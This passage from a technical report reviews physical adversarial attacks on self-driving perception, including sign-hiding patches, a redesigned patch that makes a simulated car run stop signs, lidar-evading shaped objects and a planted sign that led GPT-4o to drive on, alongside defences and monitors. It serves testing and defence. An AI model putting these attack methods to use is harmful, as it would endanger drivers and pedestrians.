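With k = 10, the chance of missing every frame in a given ten-frame window is about 3% at a 70% miss rate and about 60% at a 95% miss rate, so the tracker compensates for most of the weaker attack but not the stronger one. The total risk is higher because an approach contains many such windows. At a 70% miss rate, the chance of ten successive misses somewhere in 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, is about 26%.

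This rule protects only objects that the tracker has already confirmed. To avoid false alarms, many trackers need several detections in a row before they accept a new object. If a tracker needs four and the detector misses the object in 70% of frames, the chance of confirmation in any given four frames is below 1%. The tracker may therefore never confirm a sign that carries the patch from the moment it comes into view.

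Real frames are not independent either. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, a car moves only 67 cm between frames, so the detector sees almost the same patch from almost the same angle in the same light. If it misses one frame, it will probably miss the next. In an extreme case, a detector might miss every frame in 70% of approaches and none in the rest. Its miss rate would still be 70%, but the chance of ten successive misses would be 70%, compared with 3% if the frames were independent. Testers should therefore run the tracker on real sequences of frames and log the longest run of misses, because an average miss rate doesn't show whether misses are clustered.

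### Hiding stop signs from a simulated car

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap for attacks that hide an object from a camera. It tested three published attacks that put a patch on a stop sign, using three versions of the fast detector YOLO and the slower Faster R-CNN.

The researchers printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. In each frame, the software randomly deleted the simulator's correct detection at the miss rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from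 OpenPilot. The test was closed-loop because the car's braking changed its distance from the sign, and therefore the miss rate in the next frame.

The most successful attack hid the sign from its detector in 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. The average over all five combinations of attack and detector was about 45%. Yet the car did not drive past the stop line in any of these runs.

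The distance at which the misses happened explains most of this. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop under hard braking. Under one of the attacks, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had confirmed the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% average is also misleading. YOLO v2, the detector in that test, could not detect even a clean sign from more than 20 m away, and five of the nine ranges were beyond that distance. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66% for the clean sign, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points.

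### Redesigning the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks compute their patches. The earlier methods gave equal weight to every size at which the sign could appear in the image. But a sign of width L at distance D covers s = fL/D pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If a car drives at a steady speed v and its camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of sign size is

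$$n(s) = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

The sign therefore looks small in most frames. The new method weights each apparent size s by 1/s², so a sign that looks twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. It also ignores distances too short for the car to stop, because hiding the sign no longer matters there, and distances at which the detector would miss the sign anyway.

| Detector | Speed | Ran the sign, original attack | Ran the sign, redesigned attack |
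|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. The weighting alone raised it to only 20%, and the limits on distance alone to 28%. The single failure of YOLO v5 at 25 mph also needed an extra smoothing step. The researchers say the table covers only the speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. But their main results list no failures with a clean sign at any speed, so it is unclear why they left some speeds out.

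The car did run the sign under one of the original attacks, in 5 of 10 runs at 35 mph, when the tracker dropped objects after five misses and the car braked at 3.4 m/s². When it braked at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to react to the sign at a distance where this attack hid it in almost every frame. A vehicle that brakes gently for its passengers' comfort may therefore be easier to attack. However, the researchers list no runs with a clean sign at these settings, so the detector might have missed the sign in some of the failed runs even without the patch.

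Pedestrians were also easier to hide than stop signs. An earlier attack, printed as a patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt, caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%. The paper abstract's claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds only for stop signs under the main settings.

All of these attacks assume full knowledge of the detector. The random deletions also treat misses within each distance range as independent, but clustered misses could have made the original attacks more successful than the simulation suggests.

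### Altered signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same three attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at a security conference in February 2025. They computed the patches on publicly available detectors because the cars' own software was secret. They then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector.

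Two combinations always fooled the car being tested, and the other 28 never did. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised speed limit signs with patches on them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. An attack can therefore work every time on one function of one car and fail everywhere else, which neither average shows.

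The researchers suggest that a major reason for the low rate is that the cars store signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. Trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

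Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose that a car has m separate chances to store a sign during its approach, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, but a false sign needs to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If x is 50% and m is 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The study tested only signs, but the same should apply to other features that a vehicle stores, such as phantom obstacles. A designer who lengthens the memory to protect against hidden objects should therefore also test how the vehicle discards false ones.

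The results do not prove that memory protected these cars. The car without a memory also resisted every patch, and the car that two patches fooled had one. Differences between the cars' detectors could also explain the results. The low speed may have helped too. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its sign reader gets about six times as many chances to read the sign. By the researchers' formula, the patches could work more often at road speed. The tests also measured whether the correct sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car braked.

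An older experiment had a very different result. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car around a closed track at 30 to 70 km/h, past speed limit signs they had altered to look like other limits. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers also counted a sign as successful if it made the reader freeze for about a minute.

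The two rates are not comparable, because Morgulis and colleagues changed what a sign appeared to mean instead of hiding it, and they tested a much older car. They also showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television in front of a camera and kept about 100 that fooled a different network from more than 90% of viewing angles. From these, they picked the most promising by hand and printed them. The 40% is the success rate of the printed signs, which is the relevant figure if an attacker can select signs the same way.

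### From recorded images to a closed track

A sensible order of tests starts with recorded images, then moves to closed-loop simulation, a small vehicle and finally a full-size vehicle on a closed track. Each stage is more realistic than the one before but allows fewer runs.

Recorded images let testers try thousands of surfaces in an hour and repeat each test exactly. Many attack studies still use nothing else. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90% against networks that classify traffic signs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on objects in photographs using mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects. The score averaged 28.3% with the adversarial patch and 50.5% with a plain white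 one, so the pattern had a large effect beyond covering part of the object. Zhu and colleagues also used a driving simulator, but only to produce images from several viewpoints. That test was still component-level because no simulated car had to react to the patch.

Results from recorded images, like the planners' open-loop scores, can't be converted into crash rates. They can exaggerate a danger by leaving out the tracker and averaging over distances where the result makes no difference. They can also fail to show how one mistake leads to the next.

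Closed-loop simulation adds the tracker, the planner and the vehicle's own movement, and a crash damages no hardware. Its main weakness is the sensor data, since a trained network may respond differently to a rendered puddle or patch than to a real one. The stop-sign study reduced this problem by using miss rates measured on printed signs, but those rates came from a phone camera. They also depended only on distance, so they would not have changed if the simulated car had drifted sideways or pitched forward under braking.

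Testing on a small vehicle adds a real camera, real delays and real light. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) trained a network to steer small research vehicles along a track from a single camera image. Most of their attacks required the attacker to have already broken into the software, but one needed only a projector to cast false lane lines onto the ground. In each of ten trials, a vehicle drove normally for five seconds, and then the projector came on for eight. The average steering deviation was 0.274 on the vehicle's own scale, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack.

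This is good evidence that projected lines can change a moving vehicle's steering. The researchers did not measure the vehicle's true path, so the result does not show how far it went off course or whether it would have left a lane. Another control run, with plain light of the same brightness, would show whether the steering changed because of the lines or only because of the light.

Small vehicles can also make an attack look more dangerous than it would be for a car. The one in this test had one camera and no other sensors to check it against, and its network computed a steering target directly from an image, without a tracker or a memory for signs. But it moved at only 1 to 2 m/s. Nguyen and colleagues found that above 3 m/s its steering became unstable even without an attack, which made the attack's effects harder to identify. A scaled-down surface can also have the wrong texture or reflectance,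 because tyres, lidar beams and camera pixels do not shrink with the track.

On a closed track, testers can run the real vehicle, sensors and software at realistic speeds, which no earlier stage allows. But track tests are slow, so they may include too few runs to detect rarer failures. In the production-car study, three runs per sign took more than two hours for each car. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs would have taken at least ten hours, and that the changing sunlight would have made the results hard to compare. It can also be hard to tell which of several causes produced a result, as in the painted-wall tests, where the two cars differed in hardware, software and lighting.

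Testers should take the worst scenes and their control runs from each stage to the next. They should also include some scenes that passed, to find out which dangers the earlier stage misses. When two stages give different results, testers can use the logs to find out why. If a patch fools the detector in recorded images but the simulated car still stops, the tracker may have kept track of the object. If a patch works in simulation but not on the track, they can run the track recording through the detector separately. A correct detection would suggest that the simulator's images were wrong, and a missed detection would suggest that a later part of the vehicle made up for the error.

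### How many runs are enough

A vehicle that passes every run may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for 30 runs or more. With 300 runs and no failures, the true rate is probably below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault does not restore the 1% limit, because the earlier runs tested different software.

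By the same formula, three runs without success are consistent with an attack that works up to 63% of the time, and ten runs with one that works up to 26% of the time. Some of the 28 combinations that never fooled a production car could therefore work occasionally. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcome, since every combination gave the same result three times and each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign. That is reasonable evidence that the attacks don't succeed often, but it can't rule out success on one approach in ten.

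The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet, so 300 dry runs set no limit on the failure rate in rain. Runs on the same afternoon, over the same patch and with the same car are so alike that 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 independent runs. All the frames from one approach count as a single test of the vehicle, even if there are 400 of them.

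The assumption fails when an opponent chooses the conditions. Suppose a vehicle fails with only one in 10,000 possible arrangements of marks on the road. A test of 300 randomly chosen arrangements has a 3% chance of including that one, so the vehicle will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds the arrangement can use it every day, and the failure rate on that road could then be close to 100%.

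Tests against an opponent therefore have to search for the worst case. Like PlanFuzz, they need a measure of how close each run came to failure. For lane keeping, this could be the car's smallest distance from the lane line. For a hidden obstacle, it could be how far the car still was from the last possible braking point when the tracker confirmed the obstacle. Most of the searching should happen in the cheap early stages, as with the altered speed signs selected on a television screen.

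Testers should then repeat the worst arrangements many times on the real vehicle to estimate how reliably an attacker could make it fail. They should report this failure rate separately from the rate under randomly chosen conditions, which indicates how often accidental hazards will cause failures.

If the search finds no failure, the 3/n formula does not apply, because the arrangements were not chosen at random. The report should instead state how many arrangements the testers tried, what they knew about the software and which search methods they used. They can also check the search by running it on a copy of the software with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, finding no failure in the original software is not reassuring.

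## Strengthening perception against altered surroundings

Once a search has found surfaces that fool the machine, its developers can filter the images, retrain the network, compare the network's output with other sources or check that output as the machine drives. Any of these defences can look effective against the surface that exposed the fault. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs around it, is a harder test.

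### Filtering the image

The simplest defence cleans each camera image before the network processes it. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against the dirty road patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction leaves fewer brightness levels, and median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The fourth filter adds random noise, and the fifth uses a network to compress and rebuild the image.

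The attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time at filter settings that left OpenPilot's normal driving intact. Stronger settings reduced its success but also made the car leave its lane on unaltered roads. Researchers had developed these filters mainly for changes too small for a person to notice, and a blur that removes such changes does little to a stain that covers hundreds of pixels.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had more success with median smoothing in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Smoothing cut the success rate of objects shaped to escape detection to 66% without reducing the detection of normal objects. They did not redesign the objects to get past the smoothing, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

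Filters have to be fast, because at 20 frames a second all the software together has 50 milliseconds per frame. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a filter that softens areas of sharp contrast and takes about 10 milliseconds. The attack used a patch to steer a car along a route the attacker chose. In four of the runs counted as failed attacks, the car still completed 98% to 99% of that route. Filters that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, took about 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 m.

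Randomness in diffusion models makes it harder for an attacker to find a patch that works. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks bypassed many defences, including SAC, which tries to find and remove the patch. They had less effect on DIFFender, a diffusion-based defence. They also had little effect on PAD, which looks for properties that most patches share, because a patch without those properties is weaker. These results come from object detectors, and a patch that looks like a road repair may not have the properties PAD looks for.

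A filter can also create a weakness. Shadow removal, for example, may do so when sunlit strips look like lane lines. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a real-world trial in which such strips made a car with a Comma 3X, which runs OpenPilot, leave its lane. After adding a filter, developers should therefore repeat the whole lane test, including on surfaces that caused no trouble before.

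### Training on altered scenes

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. It repeatedly finds the worst change an attacker could make, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part is the attack formula from the introduction to adversarial examples. The outer part averages the resulting loss over the training images and reduces it.

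Each step of the inner search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a 20-step search takes roughly 21 times as much computing. Cao and colleagues were limited to two steps because each one had to simulate how a solid object would look. After 900 passes through the training data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. They suggest that two steps were too few to find strong attacks. Mixing attacked examples into the training data took less computing and worked better. It reduced the attack's success from 100% to 69%, and the network still detected every normal object.

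Training helps most with the changes in Δ and may do little for others. In the ANYmal tests, a walking controller retrained against pushes to the left was vulnerable to pushes to the right. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that training on varied images partly protected the planner GTRS-Aug from patches, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the very short recording. Any protection did not extend to tiny changes to the whole front-camera image, which raised the planner's collision rate from 9.5% to 45%.

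There is less evidence for lane detection. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic tested patches on four lane-detection networks in a simulator. They cite earlier work in which ordinary training on varied images seemed ineffective, and call for an evaluation of adversarial training. Until someone evaluates it, developers can add images of real tar seams, repairs and slatted shadows to the training data, since these also occur by accident. They should then check that the network still detects faint but genuine lines.

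### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer for a particular image. PatchCleanser, a well-known example, classifies the image many times with different parts blanked out:

1. The designer chooses a set of square masks such that at least one mask will completely cover the patch, wherever it is. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, 36 overlapping masks of 9 by 9 are enough.
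2. The software classifies the image under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label.
3. If they don't, the software takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, the software outputs it.
4. If none of these labels passes that test, the software outputs the majority label.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. One mask hides the patch, so the label under that mask is correct and stays correct whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong label can't stay unchanged under every second mask, because one of those masks also hides the patch and changes the label to the correct one. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the attacker prints, even if the attacker knows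 the defence.

Masking defences against adversarial patches assume that a network can still recognise an image when part of it is covered. Traffic signs often break this assumption, because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that two normally trained networks could be certified on only 1.7% and 4.8% of sign images. Training the networks on images with the same masks raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%. For comparison, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the certified accuracy of PatchCleanser, a masking defence, as 62.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, for patches covering 2% of the image.

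The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered signs. The better network read 99.2% of them correctly with normal training and no defence, but 93.7% with the masks and the new training, so it misread about eight times as many. On signs with digital patches, the defended network was right 85.7% of the time, but Saxena and colleagues computed these patches for the undefended network. An adaptive attacker could use the same patches or find better ones, so accuracy against such an attacker should be between 60.0% and 85.7%.

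The defence also needs 36 to 666 classifications per image, or 720 to 13,320 a second for one sign at 20 frames a second. The certificate applies to one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or about 9 cm across on a 60 cm sign that fills the frame. It does not cover a larger sticker or two stickers far apart.

Masking suits road surfaces much less well. The standard dirty road patch was 5.4 m wide, so a mask that covered it would hide a whole 3.6 m lane and its markings. A lane detector also outputs a curve instead of a single label, so the vote would need a new definition of agreement.

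A car on the road also can't tell whether the current frame is among the 60%, because developers calculate the certificate from clean images with known labels, and the car has neither. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method to certify a corrected answer for images that already contain a patch. If independent tests support this, a vehicle could treat certified and uncertified answers differently as it drives.

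### Why disagreement between sensors is informative

Masking uses only one camera image. A second sensor can provide evidence unaffected by a printed pattern. If the camera shows open road but lidar shows a surface 15 m ahead, at least one is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down before determining which.

When lidar and the camera disagree, which one to trust depends on what is being judged. Lidar measures distance directly, so its estimate deserves more weight for a painted wall, but less when the beam passes through the outline of a possible mirror. The camera is better for judging the colour of a light or reading the words on a sign. Lidar can help tell whether a bright strip in a shadow is road paint or sunlight. Because it supplies its own light, it can record a brighter echo from real paint, but sunlight on plain asphalt should not produce one.

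The rule for combining sensors also determines which errors the vehicle makes. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100, independently of each other, and each reports one phantom obstacle per 1,000 km. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses one obstacle in 10,000 but brakes for about two phantoms per 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids nearly all the phantoms but misses almost two obstacles in 100. The figure of one in 10,000 assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it does not hold against an attacker who affects both at once.

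*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes two main designs for combining sensor data. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before object detection. Late fusion matches lists of objects produced separately from each sensor. Early fusion can use more detail, but late fusion leaves separate results that a monitor can compare. Testers should log objects that only one sensor reported, because these disappear from the combined list if the matching rule requires sensors to agree.

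Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies attack one sensor at a time, and few test fused systems or use real roads. Defences that check whether sensors agree are also scarce. It is therefore uncertain how well fusion protects a real vehicle, although the principle is sound.

### Objects that evade camera and lidar together

Cao and colleagues tested that principle directly. A sticker hardly affects lidar, but changing an object's shape alters both its image and the positions of its lidar points. The researchers used a computer search to slightly deform a traffic cone and other objects until both the camera and lidar detectors missed them. The attack required full knowledge of the software and succeeded more than 91% of the time on recorded street scenes.

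In a physical test, the researchers drove around a printed cube 75 cm across. Apollo's lidar network detected it in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. They had lost access to the car by the time they wanted to add a camera, so they used a small-scale cone and road. The lidar and camera networks both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. But these positions correspond to 3 to 3.5 m from a real car, too close for it to stop from 30 km/h even under hard braking.

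In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone at 30 km/h in all 100 runs, and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. Neither detector reported the altered cone in any frame, so a different rule for fusing their reports would not have helped. The researchers did not test networks that combine the sensors' data internally, and never drove a complete system towards a real altered object.

The lidar still received pulses from the cube, but the network failed to recognise it. A simpler check that stops the car for any solid group of points above the road might have detected it. A check like this made Autoware stop for an unidentified phantom. It would need no training, but it would also stop the car for tall grass and plastic bags.

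Later attacks weaken the assumption that at least one sensor will always be right. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used false laser signals to deceive eight perception systems, some of which also used cameras. An object's outline in a camera image shows its direction but not its distance, so false lidar points anywhere along that direction can seem to agree with the image. The survey also describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used one object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

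*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals, and reports 85.5% success in simulation. This rate is for PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar, so it is weak evidence of how often a fused system would treat the phantom as real. Nobody has yet built the equipment for this attack. Laser attacks also need active equipment near the road, so a shaped object is the more relevant danger for altered terrain.

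### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla has long argued for using cameras alone. Sato and colleagues quote Elon Musk, its chief executive, calling lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" in 2019. The strongest argument for this approach is that roads are designed for human vision. Lines, signs and traffic lights convey information in visible light, and people drive without lasers. On this view, most remaining errors come from poor interpretation, which more data and better networks can fix. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car, where they can record the rare scenes that the networks need for training. A second type of sensor adds its own false detections, and the system must then decide which sensor to trust. The Cybertruck that stopped for the painted wall supports part of this case.

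Companies such as Waymo add lidar and radar because they want a backup that fails for different reasons than cameras do. A printed pattern can change the distance a network infers from an image, but it can't change how long a laser pulse takes to return. Independence between sensors matters more in a driverless vehicle than in a supervised car, because no attentive person is there to correct a camera's mistake. The price of the extra sensors also matters less in a taxi that is in use all day. Sato and colleagues put a lidar at $4,000 or more, but their figure is from about 2018.

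The debate between camera-only and lidar designs often concerns ordinary driving, where good interpretation of images may be enough. For altered surroundings, the narrower question is whether one cheap change can mislead every source of information the vehicle has. When cameras are the only source, the estimates of lanes, distance and free space can all depend on the same altered pixels. If the vehicle also has lidar, an attacker must shape an object or place a mirror as well as print a picture. This offers real protection against deception about obstacles, but only a little against false lines. The size of the benefit is unknown because there seems to be no published trial of both designs on the same altered scenes.

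### Stored maps and roads that have changed

A map is another source that a new patch can't alter. If the camera detects a left bend where the map shows a straight road, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the detection. Sato and colleagues consider this more practical for ordinary cars than lidar, but someone must survey every road and keep the map current. They quote Tesla calling the approach "non-scalable" in 2020.

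Comparing detected lane lines with the map requires some tolerance, because the vehicle's estimates of its position and heading are never exact. If the position is 10 cm out and the heading is one degree out, a correct lane line 30 m ahead appears 0.62 m from its place on the map. At 10 m, the mismatch is 0.27 m. A fixed tolerance of 0.62 m would prevent false alarms at both distances, but would allow a false lane to move a car beyond the 0.285 m margin on a narrow local road. The tolerance should therefore shrink as the line gets closer.

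When workers have really moved the lane, the map is wrong, but a map can't protect a vehicle that always follows new paint. The vehicle should slow down and check for evidence that doesn't depend on the paint, such as the movement of other traffic, barriers or a notice from the road authority. If that doesn't settle the question, it can request help from a remote assistant.

If 50 other cars in the fleet report a new line on the road, the map's owner can be confident that the line exists but not that anyone authorised it, because a false line would produce the same reports. An operator could use such reports to start a check quickly, but wait for confirmation from a person or the road authority before changing the map.

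Maps also can't supply facts that change from minute to minute. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes a research vehicle that matched the traffic lights it detected to their positions on a detailed map. A printed patch under a light still made the system read red as green. The system could use the map to confirm that a light was there, but not to check its colour.

### Checking perception while the vehicle drives

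A runtime monitor checks for signs that perception has failed. Some monitors test perception's output against physical constraints. For example, a line can't move half a metre across the road between frames, and an object that looks twice as tall after a car has driven 10 m towards it must have been 20 m away at the start. MirrorGuard applies this kind of check to lidar.

Other monitors use rules about sequences. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing, and another that turns the highway code into statements software can check. A third learns the usual size of objects in each part of the image. These methods suit errors that come and go or break a known pattern.

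*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) shows how large the signal can be. It measures the similarity of the objects detected in successive lidar frames as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where A and B are the two sets of objects. If 8 of 10 different objects appear in both frames, J is 0.8. The typical value was about 0.8 in normal driving and below 0.3 under attack. However, the attacks altered the data digitally, in a system where vehicles share what they detect. A printed patch lies still, and the dirty road patch works only if it bends the detected lane consistently for many frames. Its error could therefore pass a consistency check that catches digital attacks.

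*AD²* (2026) proposes comparing images from cameras with overlapping views, as well as successive frames. This could help when a pattern works from only one angle, but it can't help with a plain false line, which is really on the road and so appears in both views.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a monitor for models that explain their decisions in words. The monitor compares the explanation with the path and raises an alarm if they conflict, for example if the model describes keeping its distance but its path accelerates. Adding information about the shape of the lane mainly reduced false alarms, many of which occurred because the monitor mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. The improved monitor flagged all 7 unsafe paths that people had judged inconsistent with the explanation, but with only 7 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about a third. It would also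 miss an unsafe decision that matches its explanation, as when GPT-4o decided to drive on and gave a planted sign as its reason.

A monitor can also estimate how much an input differs from the training data, as EVORA does for terrain. This helps detect strange objects, although many of them are harmless. It doesn't help with ground made to look familiar, and an adaptive attacker can also test patterns against the monitor and keep only those that fool the network without raising an alarm.

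### How a small false-alarm rate becomes frequent braking

Suppose a monitor makes one decision a second, raises a false alarm in 0.01% of those decisions, and detects 99% of altered surfaces. Suppose also that a vehicle meets one altered surface in every 1,000 hours of driving, which is probably far too high a rate for most roads.

In 1,000 hours, the monitor makes 3.6 million decisions. It produces about 360 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 correct ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

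$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99+360} \approx 0.27\%$$

A vehicle that drives eight hours a day would brake needlessly almost three times a day. A fleet of 4,000 would do so about 11,500 times a day, and each time could cause a rear-end collision. The monitor could be wrong only once in 3.6 million decisions if each vehicle is to have no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

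Requiring an alarm to persist for several frames reduces the number of false alarms. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that a persistence rule for obstacles cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. The same reduction in this example would leave about 131 false alarms per 1,000 hours. However, waiting also delays the response to real hazards. At 20 frames per second, waiting five extra frames adds a quarter of a second, in which a vehicle at 65 mph travels about 7 m.

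A high threshold can also keep a system from braking when it should. Sato and colleagues suggest that automatic emergency braking failed in the Camry tests because Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, which prevents false alarms in normal driving.

A better response is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, the vehicle could increase its following distance and give more weight to another sensor, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Hard braking should require stronger evidence, such as an obstacle that a second sensor confirms. Testers should report false alarms per hour as well as per decision, because a vehicle that makes many decisions an hour can have frequent false alarms even at a rate of 0.01% per decision.

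### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Except where a certificate applies, a defence has no proven strength until testers have tried to design around it. They should include the defence in the search itself:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L\big(f(D_r(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

D stands for the defence and r for any random choices it makes. The search looks for a pattern that still works after filtering, on average across the filter's random choices. If the defence is a monitor, the search should also penalise any pattern that sets off an alarm.

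Some results suggest that the search for an adaptive attack was faulty. The adaptive attack should do at least as well as the old patches, because the attacker could reuse them, and it should succeed more often as the permitted patch grows. If a pattern covering the entire road has no effect, the search has probably failed. Testing patterns computed for other networks is another useful check, as in the lane tests.

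Testers should measure normal driving at the same settings. Otherwise, a filter can look effective only because it removes too much of the camera image. They should then run the best adaptive patterns in a closed-loop test, since a defence that reduces the error in each frame may keep a car in its lane even if the detector is still wrong.

### Matching the defence to the surface

Only a few of the entries below are based on direct tests. The others are inferred from how each source works, and the monitor column covers only attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor.

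| Altered surroundings | Retraining | Lidar or radar | Stored map | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed road patch | Unproven for lanes | Little help, unless lidar can detect the real lines | Shows that the lane should not bend | May miss a steady error |
| False painted line | May also hide faint real lines | Little help | Useful until the road really changes | Little help if the line fits the road |
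| Sunlit strip in a shadow | Include such shadows in the data | Lidar should find no paint | Useful | Can check whether the strip moves with the sun |
| Marking that shifts an object's distance | Must cover many patterns | Measures the distance directly | No help with moving objects | Can compare growth in the image with speed |
| Picture of a road on a wall | Possible, but untested | Detects the wall | Misleading if the mapped road continues behind it | Camera and lidar disagree |
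| Mirror | A trained filter missed half the phantom points at new angles | A second lidar at another position may disagree | Can record permanent mirrors | MirrorGuard removes phantoms but doesn't reveal hidden objects |
| Object shaped to evade detection | Reduced the attack's success to 69% | Radar might help | No record of a new object | Can stop for any solid group of lidar points |
| Patch on a sign | Masking certifies 60% of signs for small patches | Can't read the sign | Can record the sign and its meaning | Can compare with the sign stored in memory |
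| Hole under turf | Fails if the turf looks the same | Measures only the cover | No record of a new hole | Detects the drop only at first contact |

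## Planning for the failures that remain

No defence catches every altered surface, so an operator also has to decide what a vehicle should do when it cannot confirm that the ground ahead is safe, and how to protect the rest of the fleet afterwards. Waymo's 2026 recalls are useful examples, although they involved flooded roads and closed freeway lanes rather than deliberate traps.

### What a vehicle should do when it doubts the ground

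The first step is to slow down. A vehicle should go no faster than a speed from which it can stop on ground it has already checked. If that ground extends D metres ahead, the brakes take τ seconds to act and the friction coefficient is μ, the highest safe speed is

$$v = \mu g\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2D}{\mu g}} - \tau\right)$$

Suppose that μ is 0.4 on a wet road and τ is 0.5 seconds. With 20 m of good road left before a sheet of water, the limit is 10.7 m/s, or 24 mph. With 5 m left it is 4.6 m/s, or 10 mph, and at the water's edge it is zero. Slowing down gives the vehicle time to learn more about the water, but if it learns nothing, it has to stop. A rule that only reduces speed by a fixed amount would still let the vehicle drive into the water.

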